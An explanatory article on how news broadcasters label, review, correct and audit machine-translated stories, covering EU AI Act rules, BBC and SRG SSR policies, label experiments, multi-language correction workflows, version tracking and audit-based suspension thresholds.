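The code is voluntary, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. Signatories must put the label where readers will see it immediately, such as near the headline, so a line at the end of the article would probably not comply. The BBC puts its notice at the end of translated articles, as Tobitt reported in 2025, but it probably doesn't need a label under EU law because journalists approve those articles.

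### Broadcasters' own rules

The BBC has chosen to label translations anyway. Its advice, updated in May 2026, tells staff to disclose AI use in news if it had a significant impact on the content (BBC, 2026). Journalists should disclose AI use when they publish a whole article translated with it, but need not mention using an AI transcript of a press conference for research.

SRG SSR, the Swiss public broadcaster, has almost the same labelling rule as the EU. According to *Using artificial intelligence* (SRG SSR, 2026), the broadcaster's national rules have been in force since 1 June 2026 and require a label only if nobody reviewed the translation before publication.

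| Rule | Unreviewed translation | Translation reviewed by a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Label | No label |
| SRG SSR | Label | No label |
| BBC | Label | Label |

The BBC's *Guidance* (2025) calls for "careful human editorial oversight" of translation technology and makes a senior editor accountable for each use of AI. SRG SSR requires a "defined quality-control process" for translations and a named owner for every AI system. Neither broadcaster specifies that the reviewer must compare the translation with the original.

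The best argument against labelling reviewed translations is that readers will stop noticing the labels. In *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026), an EBU lawyer warns that labels would "lose their meaning exactly where it matters most". The lawyer was objecting to a broad definition of deepfakes, but this could also happen on a news site where most stories carry the same line about translation.

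A label on a reviewed translation is still worth having if it gives readers something they can use. Swissinfo, SRG's service for audiences abroad, tells readers of its translated agency news that a journalist reviewed the text, and gives an email address for questions. A sample label from the BBC describes an article as "written and reviewed by a journalist, using AI to assist with translation". A reader can't tell from this whether the reviewer saw the original. A better label would read: "Software translated this story from English. An editor who reads both languages compared it with the original." It would link to the original and to a complaint form. The broadcaster could use this label only if an editor had compared the two.

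Broadcasters still have a duty to be accurate when they label or review a machine translation. *Section 3*, the accuracy chapter of the BBC's editorial guidelines, ranks accuracy above speed in news and requires staff to correct serious errors quickly and clearly. The BBC's agreement with the government also binds it to the accuracy requirements of Ofcom, the UK broadcasting regulator. The BBC's own standard is broader because it covers all BBC output, including translations.

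### Whether a label can replace review

The AI Act treats a label and a review as alternatives, so a broadcaster might conclude that they protect readers equally well. The case for relying on a label is that readers who know a machine translated the story can decide how far to trust it.

Experiments suggest that labels make readers more suspicious without helping them find errors. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false. Labelling a headline "false" lowered ratings about three times as much. Participants assumed that AI had written the labelled headlines without supervision, so an "AI" label with no further explanation may mislead readers of a carefully checked translation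 about how the newsroom produced it.

More specific labels don't necessarily solve the problem. In the hospital experiment, physicians who saw a quality label on each sentence still approved many dangerous translations. A general notice on a news story contains less information than those labels.

The European Commission tested designs for its own AI icon in several EU countries. People noticed and understood the icon better when it included a word such as "modified". The tests did not measure whether the icon helped people detect false statements. The code describes the label as "not aimed at providing individuals with information about the trustworthiness of the content".

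Suppose one story in 100 contains a critical error, and a label on all 100 leads a reader to disregard ten at random. The reader has a 10% chance of avoiding the false story and misses nine or ten true ones. A bilingual reviewer who catches 70% of critical errors would raise that chance to 70% without causing the reader to miss any true stories. A label also does very little for a person whom a false story calls a criminal.

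A label is better than nothing when review is impossible, as with some live subtitles, but it shouldn't affect the decision to check a story. Swiss media organisations seem to recognise that labels are not enough. Sperlich's *Swiss media industry adopts AI code* reports that publishers and SRG have agreed on binding rules on AI, due to take effect by the end of 2026. Digital Watch's *Swiss media groups launch responsible AI journalism framework* notes that the rules also cover editorial responsibility and complaints.

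### Correcting a story in several languages

Suppose a Finnish broadcaster reports that police suspect a businessman of fraud. Software translates the story into English, and the English says that a court has convicted him. The software then uses the English to produce Portuguese, Greek and Polish versions. A reader in Lisbon knows the case and complains. The correction should go like this:

1. **Receive the complaint.** The reader writes in Portuguese, so someone who reads Portuguese has to check the inbox every day. That person saves a copy of the page and records the disputed sentence. Because the story accuses an identifiable man, an editor takes it down while colleagues investigate. A newsroom should also call its lawyers at this point, as the BBC requires when staff believe they have broadcast a defamatory inaccuracy.
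2. **Compare the versions.** The Portuguese matches the English, so a reviewer who stopped there would reject the complaint. Someone then has to compare the English with the Finnish, where the mistake becomes clear. If nobody in Lisbon reads Finnish, the reporter in Helsinki can check the English.
3. **Find every translation made from the faulty text.** The error began in the English, so the Greek and Polish versions are wrong too, although nobody has complained about them. The search also has to cover headlines, phone alerts, social media posts and partners' websites. In the first half of 2025, partners in the European exchange republished each contributed story about 1.5 times on average.
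4. **Correct all of them.** An editor in each language changes the sentence, and a second person checks the change. Someone also has to correct the stored English text, or the next translation will repeat the error. The correction stays open until every partner has confirmed it.
5. **State the change.** Each version gets a note in its own language near the top: "An earlier version of this story said that a court had convicted the businessman. Police suspect him of fraud, but no court has convicted him. The error arose in translation." The newsroom also replies to the reader, informs the businessman and posts the correction wherever it promoted the story.

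In general, the newsroom should trace the story back to the last correct version, then fix the first faulty version and everything translated from it. For example, if the mistake first appeared in the translation from English to Portuguese, only the Portuguese version and any translations made from it would need correcting.

Swissinfo's *Principles and Framework Conditions* require staff to correct errors immediately. The EU's code encourages signatories to let people report missing or incorrect AI labels, but that procedure doesn't cover a mistranslation under a correct label.

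A newsroom also has to decide which corrections need a note. A BBC policy that was online in January 2018 let staff fix a small error without a note if it didn't alter the story's editorial meaning. This works for translations as long as editors judge an error by its effect and not its length. A missing "not" is only one word, but it needs a note. Deleting the story without explanation would stop new readers from seeing the mistake but leave earlier readers believing it.

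### When the original story changes

An accurate translation can also become wrong when the original story is corrected. Suppose the BBC reports in English that 17 people died in a fire, and its Polish, Hungarian and Romanian teams publish faithful translations at 9.30. At 10.15, the English desk learns that the number is seven and corrects its story. If the publishing software stores the four stories as separate articles, the translations don't change, and readers in Warsaw still see 17 even though the BBC knows the number is wrong.

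The Polish editors may not notice, because their text matched the English when they checked it. To prevent this, the software has to link each translation to the exact version of the text it came from. The record for the Polish story might look like this:

| Record | Polish story |
|---|---|
| Original story | English fire report |
| Version translated | 3 |
| Current version of the original | 4 |
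| Reviewer | Polish editor, who read both texts |
| Published on | Polish website, Facebook and one partner site |

Once the English story reaches version 4, the software can list every translation made from version 3 or earlier and send the changed sentence to the editors responsible for those translations. If a story passes through an intermediate language, the record needs a link for each step. An editor who copies a translation into another system by hand breaks the link, so the exchange should attach the original story's ID number to every copy.

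The software shouldn't automatically replace the Polish story with a new translation. That could delete any reporting the Polish team has added. Without review, the new version could also introduce an error and lose the exception from the labelling rule. While an editor checks the change, the software can add a sentence that translators have approved in advance: "The original of this story has been corrected, and we are checking this version."

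Editors will start to ignore these alerts if they get one for every spelling correction. The person who changes the original should therefore mark whether the change affects a fact. Changes to names, numbers, accusations and legal outcomes should always trigger an alert.

### Auditing published stories

To find errors that readers don't report, a broadcaster has to check its published stories. Each month, it could draw 100 stories at random in each language and give them to bilingual reviewers who had no part in producing them. The reviewers could be freelance translators, university staff or journalists from another broadcaster in the exchange. At one second per word, 100 stories of 600 words would take each reviewer about 17 hours.

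The auditors should compare the version readers saw with both the text the software translated and the current original, so they can find outdated translations as well as mistranslations. Each language needs its own sample, or errors like the Punjabi one in California's courts will go unnoticed.

An audit can also show how much the complaints system misses. Suppose a service publishes 1,200 stories in a month, readers report one critical error, and auditors find two in their sample of 100. The best estimate is that 24 stories contained such an error, so readers reported about one in 24. But two errors are too few for a precise estimate, and the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about three to 84. A year of audits would narrow that range considerably.

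The broadcaster should publish the results in an error log, with one entry for each critical error. Each entry would give the language, the date, the false statement, the correction and how long the error was online. It would also record who found the error and whether it began in the original, the machine translation or the editing. If the false statement accused someone of a crime, the log should leave out that person's name.

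One objection to publishing a log of errors is that the broadcaster will look worse than one that publishes none, and that hostile governments will quote its mistakes. These are real risks, so the log should include the number of stories audited to let readers see the error rate, such as two errors in 100 stories.

### When to suspend a language

An audit has little effect unless the broadcaster decides in advance what result would make it stop using the system. SRG SSR has a partial rule of this kind for automatic subtitles. Its staff must define quality thresholds, test them with users and monitor measures such as the error rate. In news, a person must stay involved until the software is nearly as good as a human subtitler. The rule doesn't specify any numbers, and SRG's section on text translation doesn't mention thresholds.

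To choose a number, a broadcaster has to weigh the risk of suspending a good language against the risk of missing a bad one. The table compares a language in which 0.5% of published stories have a critical error with one in which 3% do. It shows the chance that a monthly audit of 100 stories would reach each limit, assuming that the auditors find every error:

| Critical errors needed for suspension | Chance of suspension at a true rate of 0.5% | Chance of suspension at a true rate of 3% |
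|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 39% | 95% |
| 2 | 9% | 81% |
| 3 | 1% | 58% |

A limit of one would suspend the better language every two or three months. A limit of two would give that language about a 68% chance of at least one suspension over a year, though it looks reasonable for a single month. A limit of three would lower the yearly chance to about 16%, and the worse language would still have a 93% chance of being suspended within three months.

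A sensible compromise is to respond in two stages. If auditors find two critical errors, the broadcaster gives every story in that language a full bilingual review while the auditors check another sample. If they find three, the broadcaster suspends machine translation into that language. A single false accusation against a named person should trigger the full review, since waiting for a second would be hard to defend.

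An editor outside the language service should have the power to suspend it, under a rule the broadcaster published before launch. The head of the service shouldn't make this decision alone, because that person has an audience target to meet. Suspension can be temporary, although NHK closed its service for good. The team can continue with original reporting and a few human translations while someone looks for the cause, then resume machine translation once it has passed a new launch test.
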